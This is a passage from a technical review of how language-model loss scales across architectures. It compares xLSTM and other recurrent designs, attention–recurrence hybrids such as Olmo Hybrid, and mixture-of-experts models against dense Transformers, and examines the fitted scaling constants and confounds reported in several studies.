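Several of the researchers work for NXAI, a company that develops the xLSTM, and they took the training recipe for both families from an earlier xLSTM model. Still, the best Transformer size grew as the 0.575 power of compute, close to the 0.571 that Porian and colleagues had found. This agreement supports the trend but doesn't prove that the Transformers reached their lowest possible loss.

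A bigger limitation is that Beck and colleagues chose a Llama-2 Transformer, a 2023 design in which every token attends to all earlier ones. Newer designs use sparse attention, in which a token attends to only part of the earlier text. *MassAlloc Attention* (2026) describes scaling runs that compare full attention with sparse versions, first on 4,096-token sequences and then on 32,768-token ones. Beck and colleagues didn't include a sparse Transformer, which would have much less of a disadvantage at long contexts if it matched the loss of full attention.

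Measured running times can also mislead. Beck and colleagues found that, with a 16,384-token prompt, an xLSTM took 30% to 50% less time than a Transformer of the same size to produce its first token. *Benchmarking the Computational and Representational Efficiency of State Space Models against Transformers* (Koledoye, Unachukwu and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger gap between untrained 50-million-parameter models. The Transformer took 10.7 times as long as Mamba on 4,096 tokens, although attention less than doubles the number of operations in a network of that shape. The Transformer's memory use also grew with the square of the input length, which happens when software stores every attention score. Common implementations avoid storing them, so the gap probably reflects the software more than the architecture.

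### Comparisons from 2026

No comparison from outside the xLSTM group matches the range of this one, but in *Complex KDA*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) compared several recurrent designs with Transformers at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. Their own design uses the delta rule, in which a layer multiplies its memory by (I − βkkᵀ) before writing a new value under a key k. When β = 1 and k has unit length, this erases whatever the layer had stored under k. Their model outperformed the Transformers and most of the other recurrent models, and roughly tied with Kimi Delta Attention, which it extends. They list models from Qwen, Kimi and Z.ai among those that now use delta-rule layers.

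The result agrees with the claim that recurrence can beat attention on loss, but it isn't fully independent. The researchers were testing their own proposal, and one of them, Korbinian Pöppel, co-wrote the original xLSTM paper. The comparison also covers only one model size, so it can't show how loss changes with size. *2Mamba2Furious* (2026) treats linear designs as still less accurate than ordinary attention. It reports closing the gap by giving a simplified Mamba-2 a second-order state that stays the same size as the text gets longer. Whether a recurrent model beats a Transformer at a given size therefore still depends on the recurrent model.

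### What average loss leaves out

All these comparisons rest mainly on average loss. Most tokens are fairly predictable from nearby text, so a model can do well on average and still be unable to retrieve a detail from thousands of tokens earlier. The 7-billion-parameter xLSTM carries about a million numbers per layer from one token to the next. A Transformer of the same width stores that many after 128 tokens, and 64 times as many after 8,192.

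Shen and colleagues tested retrieval by hiding a question and its answer in a long text. At 7 billion parameters, LLaMA had the worst perplexity of the four designs on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles (15.2, against 13.5 to 14.1 for the others). But it scored 59.7 on retrieval, while the linear-time models scored between 20.5 and 30.8. Doubling the training context from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens doubled LLaMA's retrieval range but didn't help the linear-time models retrieve from further back.

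Size does help, at least for some designs. HGRN2, the best of the three linear-time models at 7 billion parameters, scored 4.8 at 410 million parameters and 30.8 at 7 billion. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) gives a possible reason. In single-layer Mamba models tested with contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, recall accuracy followed a single curve that rose with the product of layer width and state size. A larger recurrent model can therefore store more, but its capacity is fixed before it processes any input, while a Transformer's memory grows with every token.

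## Hybrids of attention and recurrence

A hybrid combines recurrent layers, which need little memory, with attention layers, which can recall earlier tokens exactly. Typically most of the layers are recurrent and a minority attend to the whole text, so only that minority has to store a key and a value for every token. Developers adopted hybrids mainly to reduce the computing resources needed to process long texts. Recent studies argue that combining the two kinds of layer also lowers loss for a given amount of training compute.

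### Which models use one

*Olmo Hybrid*, by Merrill, Li and colleagues, describes the layouts of several released hybrids. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear uses delta-rule recurrence in three quarters of its layers and attention in the rest. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, released in 2026, also uses delta-rule layers. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano uses Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, in about 85% of its layers. Falcon H1 runs Mamba-2 and attention side by side within every layer. The *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes Zamba, which reuses one attention module at several depths of a Mamba network.

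Other developers make attention more efficient without recurrence. DeepSeek-V4.1 uses compressed sparse attention, according to the same report. Google's Gemma 3 mixes full attention with sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens.

MiniMax, another Chinese company, built MiniMax-01 as a hybrid of full attention and Lightning Attention, a recurrent layer whose memory fades at a fixed rate. It returned to full attention throughout in MiniMax-M2, released in October 2025. The pretraining team said that the hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the usual benchmarks, and that a weakness in complex, multi-step reasoning became clear only at larger scale. It also said that the software for linear and sparse attention was less mature. MiniMax published no scaling curves with this explanation, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments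 below, but it is a reason to distrust comparisons that stop at small sizes.

### Small tests that tracked large models

In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, an early scaling study of hybrids, Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) chose designs by training tiny networks on synthetic tasks, such as recalling a value stored under a key, copying selected tokens and compressing a sequence. They then trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Designs that scored well on the synthetic tasks also tended to have lower perplexity when trained compute-optimally. The best designs were hybrids, which beat a modern Transformer and Mamba.

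That correlation makes the tasks useful for discarding bad ideas without much compute. But it only relates task scores to which designs have lower perplexity, and a task score alone can't show whether the perplexity gap between designs grows with compute.

### Olmo Hybrid against Olmo 3

The most closely matched comparison at a realistic size is between Olmo Hybrid, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in March 2026, and Olmo 3 7B, Ai2's Transformer. Olmo 3 7B has full attention in a quarter of its layers and a 4,096-token sliding window in the rest. Merrill and colleagues replaced every sliding-window layer with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer that combines the delta rule with gradual forgetting. They also removed two of the 32 heads to keep the parameter count (7.0 billion against 6.8 billion) and training speed close to the baseline's.

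Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 each trained on about 6 trillion tokens. Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3's final loss on a sample of web text with 35% fewer tokens, and its final accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, with 49% fewer. Olmo 3 therefore needed about 1.5 and 2.0 times as many tokens, respectively. On six other benchmarks, Olmo Hybrid's saving ranged from 19% to 58%. All these savings were measured from the two training runs.

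The benchmark scores at the end of pretraining were more mixed. The table also gives scores after mid-training, a shorter phase on selected data.

| Test | Olmo 3, pretrained | Olmo Hybrid, pretrained | Olmo 3, mid-trained | Olmo Hybrid, mid-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Science, multiple choice | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
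| Other subjects, multiple choice | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| Questions with free answers | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

The runs differed in training data and learning-rate schedule as well as architecture. Olmo Hybrid used an improved data mixture that Ai2 had made for its 32-billion-parameter model. Merrill and colleagues saw similar trends early in training with the old mixture, but they didn't repeat the full run with it.

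The halving of tokens also comes from a small difference in loss. Averaged over 11 kinds of text, the final loss was 2.17 nats for Olmo 3 and 2.14 for Olmo Hybrid. Each model had seen more than 800 tokens per parameter, so its loss was falling very slowly with more data. On the fitted curve for the Transformer, closing a gap of 0.03 nats with data alone would take roughly three times as many tokens. The saving is real, but a small effect of the better data mixture could account for part of it.

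### A better coefficient or a better exponent

The scaling study that accompanies the model is cleaner because all its models trained on the same data with the same settings. Merrill and colleagues trained Transformers, pure Gated DeltaNet models and hybrids at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. They measured each model at five amounts of data, from 10 to 160 tokens per parameter, which gave 35 results for each design. They fitted the Chinchilla law to these results once with all five constants free and once with both exponents fixed at 0.22. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets, and the row for γ is calculated from α and β.

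| Constant | Transformer | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| *All constants free* | | |
| Floor E | 1.65 (1.11–1.87) | 1.60 (1.25–1.72) |
| Exponent for size, α | 0.25 (0.14–0.34) | 0.23 (0.15–0.27) |
| Exponent for data, β | 0.21 (0.15–0.30) | 0.22 (0.18–0.27) |
| Exponent for compute, γ | 0.115 | 0.111 |
| *Exponents fixed at 0.22* | | |
| Floor E | 1.55 (1.52–1.58) | 1.58 (1.56–1.59) |
| Size coefficient A | 66.6 (61.9–69.4) | 65.1 (62.8–67.3) |
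| Data coefficient B | 94.9 (89.3–101.4) | 83.7 (79.9–87.0) |

The fits give no evidence that the hybrid has a better exponent. In the free fit, the intervals overlap almost entirely, and the hybrid's implied γ is very slightly lower than the Transformer's. *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026), Ai2's announcement of the model, calls the differences between the free fits statistically inconclusive. The only clear difference is in the data coefficient, which is 12% lower for the hybrid when the exponents are fixed. With β at 0.22, this is equivalent to training on about 1.77 times as much data, from (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22).

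The predicted losses are consistent with this reading. The hybrid's predicted loss is 3.46 nats against 3.57 at 10^18 FLOPs, and 2.27 against 2.31 at 10^22. The gap in nats shrinks, but the compute multiplier is about 1.7 at both ends, as expected for two parallel curves. The evidence is strongest in the middle of the measured range. The confidence interval for the gap excludes zero up to 10^20 FLOPs. At 10^22, which is beyond the largest run in the study, the interval runs from a 0.14-nat advantage for the hybrid to a 0.06-nat disadvantage.

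Extrapolating from the free fit, Merrill and colleagues also project that the hybrid's saving in tokens grows with model size, from 1.3 times at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 times at 70 billion. The interval at 70 billion runs from 0.71 to 5.81, and of the six sizes they list, only 3 billion has an interval that excludes 1, which would mean no saving. The projected growth comes from small differences in the floor and the size penalty that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

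The fixed fit has a problem too. At 7 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens, it predicts a loss of about 2.15 nats for both designs, because the hybrid's higher floor cancels its better data coefficient. That doesn't match the lead Ai2 measured at that size. The free fit predicts the hybrid's loss almost exactly, but its prediction for Ai2's 32-billion-parameter Transformer is off by 0.03 nats, which is as large as the lead.

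### From expressive power to data efficiency

Merrill and colleagues' theory of why hybrids should need less data begins with tasks that one kind of layer can't do. For example, suppose a program assigns values to five variables, then repeatedly swaps pairs of them. Predicting a variable's final value means applying the swaps in order. A Transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do this for arbitrarily long programs, assuming a standard conjecture about the limits of shallow circuits.

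A recurrent layer can, if its update is rich enough. In Ai2's version of Gated DeltaNet, the memory is multiplied by I − 2βkkᵀ before each write. If k = (1, −1)/√2 and β is close to 1, this matrix becomes

0 1
1 0

which swaps two stored values. The original rule, I − βkkᵀ, would average them, and the layer could no longer tell them apart.

Recurrent layers fail at a different task, looking up one entry in a list too long for their memory. Merrill and colleagues therefore combined the two tasks in what they call state-based recall. A program swaps positions in a list, and the network must then give the entry at one of them. They proved that a hybrid can solve this for any length, and that neither a pure Transformer (given the conjecture) nor a pure recurrent network can. They also trained four-layer networks on all three tasks. The table gives the accuracy of the best run for each at the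 hardest setting.

| Task | Guessing | Transformer | Recurrent | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking 64 swaps | 20% | 22% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall from 128 entries | 50% | 96% | 68% | 100% |
| State-based recall, 64 swaps and entries | 50% | 64% | 81% | 100% |

The step from these tasks to ordinary text relies on the quantization model, a theory in which language modelling consists of many separate skills. Some skills come up often and others rarely, following a power law, and a model learns each one after seeing enough relevant tokens. Merrill and colleagues add that an architecture can't properly express a fraction ε of the skills. It can still approximate them, for instance by memorising common cases, but this takes T′ relevant tokens instead of T. If it eventually learns them equally well, the data coefficient becomes

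B ∝ (1 − ε)·T^β + ε·T′^β

and β depends only on how common the skills are in the text. Greater expressive power therefore lowers B and leaves the exponent alone, as in the fixed fit. To explain a 12% difference, a Transformer would have to lack about 8% of the skills and need 100 times as many tokens for each, if the hybrid lacked none. No one has measured either number.

The prediction about exponents follows from assuming that the missing skills are spread evenly between common and rare ones. If the skills that Transformers lack were mostly rare, they would make up a growing share of what remained to be learned, and the exponent could change as well. The theory therefore doesn't rule out that architectures in general can have different exponents.

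Evidence from other hybrids suggests that expressive power isn't the whole explanation. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2026) found that hybrids built with Mamba-2 also beat Transformers, even though Mamba-2 can't perform the swap above because it only fades its memory by a single factor before each write. Ai2's Mamba-2 hybrids did worse than the Transformer at every size, but a training problem is a more likely cause than limited expressive power, because its pure Mamba-2 models did so badly (2.39 bits per byte at 1 billion parameters, against 0.68 for the Transformer). Bae and colleagues point to findings that Mamba-2 beats Gated DeltaNet when two of its settings start from the right values.

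### Can an architecture lower the floor?

Merrill and colleagues find the hybrid's advantage in a coefficient, while *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025), by researchers at Microsoft and Stanford, finds it in the irreducible loss. Its model, SambaY, mixes Mamba layers with sliding-window attention in the lower half and ends that half with a single full-attention layer. The upper half reuses the memories those layers stored instead of building its own, which makes text generation much more efficient.

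The researchers trained SambaY and a Transformer at five sizes, up to 3.4 billion parameters, using about 100 training tokens per parameter. They fitted loss to a power law in compute plus a constant floor. The floor was 0.58 nats for SambaY and 0.64 for the Transformer, and they took SambaY's lower floor as a sign that it would do better at very large scale.

If the floor is the unpredictability of the text itself, it can't depend on the model. Two designs could still have different floors if one lacked access to useful information, for example because it read shorter contexts or forgot part of what it read. That can't explain this result, because all the models trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens and the Transformer could attend to every earlier token in them, so only SambaY could have had this disadvantage. A design might also be unable to compute something at any size, but the SambaY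 paper finds no such gap between its hybrids and Transformers.

The difference much more likely comes from the fit. It estimates three constants from five points, and even a very close fit (R² of at least 0.999) leaves the floor uncertain. Both floors lie well inside the range that Karypis and colleagues couldn't narrow down with their own five models. At the exponents they fitted, halving the reducible loss would take about 100,000 times the compute, so at the sizes in the SambaY study the floor mostly reflects how much the curve bends.

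A second experiment in the same paper supports this. It kept the models at 1 billion parameters and increased the data from 100 billion to 600 billion tokens. The Transformer had a clearly higher loss throughout, but the fitted floors were almost identical, at about 1.82 nats. In the Chinchilla law, the floor at a fixed size is E + A/N^α. If E were 0.06 nats lower for SambaY, its penalty for limited size would have to be about 0.06 nats higher at exactly this size. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the floors are equal and the hybrid needs less data to approach them. The Olmo fits are just as fragile, since the hybrid has the lower floor when the exponents are free and the higher one when they are fixed.

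Neither SambaY's lower loss at the measured sizes nor the results of Phi4-mini-Flash depend on the floor. Phi4-mini-Flash is a 3.8-billion-parameter model based on SambaY, trained on 5 trillion tokens from the same corpus as Microsoft's Phi4-mini. It beat Phi4-mini on seven of eight benchmarks, including MMLU, where it scored 71.9 to Phi4-mini's 67.3.

### How much attention a hybrid needs

Bae and colleagues at Meta compared two kinds of hybrid, using models of about 1 billion parameters and 8,192-token contexts. One kind uses attention in two of its 13 layers and Mamba-2 in the rest. The other splits the heads of two layers between attention and Mamba-2, and uses only Mamba-2 in the rest. The table compares losses after 60 billion tokens and after equal compute (4.5 × 10^20 FLOPs). The last column gives scores for summarising government reports after fine-tuning.

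| Design | Loss, equal tokens | Loss, equal compute | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.750 | 2.750 | 20.6 |
| Full and sliding-window attention | 2.741 | 2.724 | 18.9 |
| Mamba-2 | 2.758 | 2.736 | 13.1 |
| Hybrid, separate layers | 2.735 | 2.716 | 19.6 |
| Hybrid, split heads | 2.728 | 2.709 | 20.8 |

At equal compute, the hybrid with separate layers has a loss 0.034 nats lower than the Transformer's. About 0.015 nats of this gap comes from learning more from the same number of tokens, and the other 0.019 from using the compute it saves per token to train on more tokens. The gain from extra tokens should grow with context length and shrink as models get wider, as it did for the xLSTM.

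An even split between attention and Mamba-2 layers gave the lowest loss at equal tokens, 2.725, but Bae and colleagues prefer a 1:5 ratio of attention to Mamba-2 layers because it generates text faster. Merrill and colleagues, using Gated DeltaNet, found that a 1:3 ratio of attention to recurrent layers was best at most of the larger sizes. Meta's hybrid with a single attention layer had a higher loss than either pure design when that layer came first (2.771) and a lower loss than both when it was in the middle (2.741).

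Bae and colleagues also looked for the best model size at five compute budgets. The best hybrids were larger and trained on fewer tokens than the best Transformers, but smaller and trained on more tokens than the best pure Mamba-2 models. These results concern how to split a budget between model size and tokens, and don't measure how fast loss falls. At equal tokens, the one-to-five hybrid led by 0.022 nats at 350 million parameters and 0.015 at 1 billion. Two sizes are too few to tell whether the curves converge or stay parallel.

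The summarisation scores are more convincing. Pure Mamba-2 has a lower loss than the Transformer at equal compute but scores far worse on a task that requires finding details in a long document. Adding two attention layers removes nearly all of the difference in score.

### Scoring the tokens that need distant context

Average loss barely reflects this weakness, as with the linear-time models. If 1% of tokens depend on distant text and a model's loss is one nat higher on each of them, its average loss rises by only 0.01 nats. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*, proposed LongPPL, which is the tested model's perplexity on only those tokens. To find them, a separate reference model predicts every token twice, once with the whole text and once with only a recent stretch of it. LongPPL includes the tokens that the reference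 model predicts much more confidently with the longer context. In this example, the logarithm of LongPPL would rise by one nat.

Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to both measures in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*. They compared a Transformer with six hybrids that alternate full attention with another type of layer. Three of the hybrids used sliding-window attention, with windows of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens, and the other three used different recurrent designs. The main runs trained models of 71 to 217 million parameters on 100 to 1,000 tokens per parameter, not counting the embedding table.

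All seven designs have almost the same predicted curve for ordinary loss. Their LongPPL curves differ widely when data is scarce, with the 2,048-token window clearly worst, and converge as training continues. The choice of efficient layer therefore seems to affect how soon a model learns to use distant text more than how well it eventually does so. The evidence for convergence is partly a projection, because the curves describe a model with 665 million parameters but were fitted to models with at most 159 million. To check the curves, Qiao and colleagues trained only the Transformer and the 128-token hybrid at the larger size.

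They tested the mechanism more directly by limiting the full-attention layers of trained hybrids to about 2,048 tokens, which raised LongPPL sharply. The same limit on the other layers barely changed it, even for recurrent layers, which can in principle carry information from any distance. In these models, almost all long-range retrieval happens in the full-attention layers.

Qiao and colleagues attribute the slow start of the hybrid with a 2,048-token window to what they call large-window laziness. A wide window already contains most of the text that helps predict the next token, so training puts little pressure on the full-attention layers to learn to look further back. Attention heads that retrieve distant details did form later in that hybrid. In 665-million-parameter models, removing the position encoding from the full-attention layers of the 128-token hybrid raised the score on RULER,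 a set of long-context tests, from 46.1 to 52.9 at 16,000 tokens.

This offers another explanation for Olmo Hybrid's results on long texts. After Ai2 extended Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 to long contexts by the same method, Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9 on RULER at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. Merrill and colleagues credit the recurrent layers. But those layers replaced attention layers with 4,096-token sliding windows, twice as wide as the windows that slowed learning most in the smaller models. Olmo Hybrid's full-attention layers may have learned to retrieve distant text better because the model had no wide-window layers to do some of the retrieval. Testing a version of Olmo 3 with much narrower windows would help separate the two explanations.

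## Mixture-of-experts models against dense models

A hybrid saves compute in the layers that move information between tokens. A mixture of experts saves it in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold most of a Transformer's parameters. The layer contains many feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one. For each token, a small network called the router scores the experts and picks the best K, often just one or two. If h is the vector that represents the token, the layer computes

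output = Σ g_i(h)·f_i(h)

where the sum runs over the chosen experts, f_i is an expert and g_i is a weight based on its score. The other experts do nothing for that token. A dense model, by contrast, uses all its parameters on every token.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its stored parameters, called the active parameters, for each token, while a dense model uses all of them. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) trained a 16-layer model with 32 experts per layer, one of them active for each token. It stored 5.0 billion parameters and used 321 million per token. Training compute depends on the active parameters, so extra experts add almost no FLOPs. But each expert learns only from the tokens that the router sends it, which in this model is about one in 32.

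### Which parameter count the loss follows

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models with 15 million to 1.3 billion active parameters and up to 512 experts. They tried three kinds of router: a learned one that spreads tokens evenly, one trained by reinforcement learning, and a fixed rule that assigns each token by its number in the vocabulary. One formula fitted all three:

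log L = a·log N + b·log E + c·log N·log E + d

N is the number of active parameters and E is the number of experts, adjusted so that the gains level off at very high counts. For the best router, a = −0.082, b = −0.108 and c = 0.009.

Loss depends on both total parameters and active parameters (those used per token), but much more on active parameters. Doubling the size of a dense model lowered the loss by about 5%. Doubling the number of experts lowered it by 2.4% at 15 million active parameters and by 1.3% at 1.3 billion. A mixture-of-experts model with 110 million active parameters and 32 experts performed like a dense model with 370 million parameters, far fewer than the first model stored in total.

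The study's best-known prediction is that the benefit of adding experts shrinks to zero as models grow. Because c is positive, this happens when N reaches 10^(−b/c), which Clark and colleagues estimated at 937 billion active parameters for the best router and about 85 billion for the other two. Beyond that size, a dense model would do just as well.

They also gave reasons to doubt the exact numbers. An error of 0.01 in b would move one of the 85-billion-parameter cutoffs to 9 billion. Every model had trained on 130 billion tokens, and they expected the cutoffs to rise with more training data. At the largest cutoff, 130 billion tokens would be only 0.14 per active parameter, against the usual 20, so the prediction is for a model with far less training data than anyone would use.

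### Why the conclusion reversed

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, reached the opposite conclusion by varying the training length, from 16 to 130 billion tokens, and the size of the experts. They measured expert size by granularity (G), the number of smaller experts into which they split each standard one. The router then picks G times as many experts, so the number of active parameters stays the same. According to their fits, a mixture trained with 10^20 FLOPs matches a dense model trained with 20 times as many, and the multiplier exceeds 40 above 10^25 FLOPs.

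Of the two changes, expert size can't explain the growth. The fitted law for mixtures is

L = 0.47 + (2.1/G^0.58 + 18.1)/N^0.115 + 30.8/D^0.147

where N here counts stored parameters, which were a fixed multiple of active ones. Granularity affects only the coefficient of the size penalty, and raising G from 1 to 16 lowers that coefficient by 8%. The dense law has exponents of 0.126 for size and 0.127 for data. The mixture therefore gains more from extra data and slightly less from extra size, which would put it at a disadvantage if the number of tokens never increased.

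Krajewski and colleagues concluded that Clark's dense models overtook the mixtures because both had too little data. Their own constants don't quite support this. At 130 billion tokens, they give a data penalty of 0.72 nats for the mixture and 1.04 for the dense model, and with that advantage the mixture stays ahead at every size.

Ludziejewski and colleagues, from an overlapping group, provide better evidence. They trained more than 280 models with standard-size experts and varied the number of tokens, and the mixture's saving still grew with compute. Their law can also recreate Clark's experiment, and the table gives the losses it predicts when every model trains on 130 billion tokens, somewhat more than their longest runs.

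| Active parameters | Dense loss | Loss with 32 experts | Reduction | Dense size with the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.79 | 2.57 | 7.8% | 350 million |
| 1 billion | 2.42 | 2.29 | 5.6% | 3.2 billion |
| 10 billion | 2.18 | 2.09 | 4.2% | 34 billion |

The percentage gain shrinks as the models grow, as Clark and colleagues observed, but in every row the mixture is still equivalent to a dense model more than three times its active size. The percentage shrinks because the loss is approaching a floor. The power law that Clark and colleagues fitted to dense models has no floor, so using it to convert the same percentages into model size gives multiples of 2.8, 2.1 and 1.7, a decline that would eventually end in a cutoff.

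The advantage also depends on training length. If every model trains on only 4 billion tokens, the law of Ludziejewski and colleagues implies that the advantage does shrink, from 2.5 times the active size at 100 million parameters to 1.6 times at 10 billion. With the best split between size and data, it grows instead. The fixed token count therefore mattered more than any other design choice, and a formula without a floor probably exaggerated its effect. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) lists six laws for these models, and only Clark's leaves out the number of training tokens. A shortage of data may also have held back the largest Switch Transformer in Google's study.

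When a fixed training compute budget is divided optimally between parameters and tokens, a mixture-of-experts model has fewer active parameters and trains on more text than a dense model. For 10^22 FLOPs, Ludziejewski and colleagues recommend 18.8 billion parameters and 89 billion tokens for a dense model, and 12.2 billion active parameters and 137 billion tokens for a mixture with 32 experts.

### How the exponents change with the number of experts

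Their law reduces to the Chinchilla formula for any fixed number of experts. In the table below, α and β are the published exponents for active parameters and data, and γ is the compute exponent they imply.

| Experts per layer | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 0.182 | 0.197 | 0.0944 |
| 2 | 0.178 | 0.207 | 0.0956 |
| 4 | 0.173 | 0.219 | 0.0967 |
| 8 | 0.168 | 0.234 | 0.0976 |
| 16 | 0.162 | 0.249 | 0.0981 |
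| 32 | 0.156 | 0.265 | 0.0981 |

As the number of experts grows, loss falls more slowly with model size and faster with data. The gain from data is slightly larger, so the compute exponent rises by about 4% and then levels off at 16 experts. All the designs share one loss floor, which makes the comparison more reliable, but the formula requires the exponents to change smoothly with the number of experts, and the paper gives no error bars for them. A 4% difference in slope is small compared with the gap between LSTMs and Transformers, but it would raise the mixture's compute multiplier by about 9% for each tenfold increase in compute.

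One theoretical analysis suggests that adding experts changes the coefficient of the scaling law but not its slope. In *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026) derives an upper bound on the error with three parts. The first falls as active parameters increase, the second is the ratio of active parameters to training examples, and the third covers the number of ways to route tokens. When size is measured in active parameters, the exponents are the same as for dense networks, and the total number of experts enters only through a logarithm.

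The bound describes the worst case, and the paper's own small experiments only partly match it. When the number of experts was at most eight times the number in use, adding more raised the loss, as the bound suggests. With larger pools, adding experts lowered it. For example, with four experts active, going from 16 to 64 lowered the loss from 2.73 to 2.37. Zoubeirou a Mayaki attributes this to experts specialising, which the theory leaves out.

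### How sparse a model should be

If extra experts add almost no FLOPs, the best model for a given compute budget may use only a small fraction of its parameters on each token. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), by Abnar and colleagues, found that larger, sparser models did better at a fixed compute budget, and that the best sparsity rose with model size.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, compared mixture-of-experts and dense models in a study of more than 300 models at Ant Group. They tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for the two kinds, and trained each model on over three times its compute-optimal number of tokens, as developers often do. They held the compute per token constant and varied the share of experts in use from 100% down to 0.8%. The lowest share gave the lowest loss at every budget from 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs. Splitting the experts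 into smaller ones lowered the loss up to a granularity of about 12 on their scale, but splitting them further raised it.

They call the compute multiplier over a dense model "efficiency leverage" and fitted it as

leverage = Â^(1.23 − 0.0761·log C + 0.0167·(log G)² − 0.117·log G)

where Â is the share of experts in use plus 0.016. That small addition makes the gains level off as the share approaches zero. With base-10 logarithms for compute and base-2 logarithms for granularity, the formula reproduces their prediction of a leverage above 7 at 10^22 FLOPs for a model that uses 3.1% of its experts at a granularity of 12. For the same design it gives 4.6 at 10^20 FLOPs and 11.5 at 10^24, an increase of about 26% for each tenfold increase in compute.

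To test the prediction, they trained Ling-mini-beta, a mixture-of-experts model that has 17.5 billion parameters and uses 0.85 billion per token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. They trained both on the same trillion tokens. The dense model learned faster at first, but the final losses were within about 0.01 of each other. Across 34 benchmarks the mixture averaged 45.5 and the dense model 44.0, although the mixture had used less than a seventh of the compute. Some individual scores differed much more, with the mixture leading by 16 points on one coding test and trailing by 12 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks.

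This is good evidence for a large multiplier at one scale, but weaker evidence that the multiplier keeps growing, because the measurements behind the growth term stop at 3 × 10^20 FLOPs and the underlying fits have no loss floor. The three laws in which training length varies give the same direction of change but different sizes.

| Law | Multiplier at 10^20 FLOPs | Growth per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|
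| Krajewski and colleagues, 64-fold expansion | 20 | about 15% |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues, 32 experts | 2.9 | 9% |
| Tian and colleagues, 3.1% of experts in use | 4.6 | 26% |

The multipliers are for a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 FLOPs. Tian and colleagues attribute the high multiplier in the first row partly to a sparser design and partly to using the same training settings for every model, which may have left the dense baseline poorly tuned.

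All three laws put the efficiency gain from mixtures of experts above a factor of two by 10^20 FLOPs and imply that it grows from there. At 10^24 FLOPs, the most cautious law gives a gain of about 4 and that of Tian and colleagues about 11. An estimate of AI progress that counts the move to mixtures of experts as a one-time doubling of efficiency would therefore understate its contribution at large scale, unless hardware reduces the gain.

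### Equal memory

FLOP counts leave out the memory taken up by idle experts, which must stay available in case the router selects them. Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, therefore compared mixtures with dense models that had the same number of stored parameters and the same compute budget. Under these constraints, increasing sparsity doesn't improve a model indefinitely, because a sparser model has fewer active parameters.

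At 2 billion stored parameters, mixtures beat the dense model when they used about 15% to 48% of their parameters per token, and did best at around 20%. The optimum was the same at 7 billion parameters, which conflicts with the earlier finding that the best sparsity rises with model size. Li and colleagues suggest that the earlier models saw too little data, because they had up to 30 billion parameters but were trained with only 10^20 FLOPs.

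The best 2-billion-parameter mixture had a loss only 0.0064 bits per character lower than the dense model's. A dense model with 1.8 times the compute had a loss 0.0049 lower than the mixture's. Interpolating between the two dense models gives the mixture a compute multiplier of about 1.4, much less than the multipliers for mixtures with no limit on the number of experts they can store.

The mixture also needed 4.6 times as many tokens to use the same compute. To equalize the data, Li and colleagues trained mixtures repeatedly on the dense model's smaller dataset. The loss rose only slightly, and the mixtures stayed ahead, but test scores fell more. The 7-billion-parameter mixture scored 32.9 on MMLU when all its text was new and 24.6 when it reused text, while a dense model with almost twice the compute scored 31.3. So the claim that mixtures outperform dense models with equal parameters,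 compute and data holds for loss but is doubtful for tests of knowledge.

Ludziejewski and colleagues included memory in their scaling law and found that the best number of experts depends on the size of the training budget relative to the memory of the hardware that will run the model. The table assumes that this memory also holds the keys and values for 16,000 tokens of context.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
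|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 16 experts | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10^22 | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10^23 | 1 (dense) | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10^24 | 1 (dense) | 1 (dense) | 16 |

When the compute budget is large but memory is limited, the model can't grow any further, so the remaining compute has to go into training on more tokens. Performance is then limited by model size rather than data, which favours a dense model because it uses all its parameters for every token.

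### Compute that a cluster can deliver

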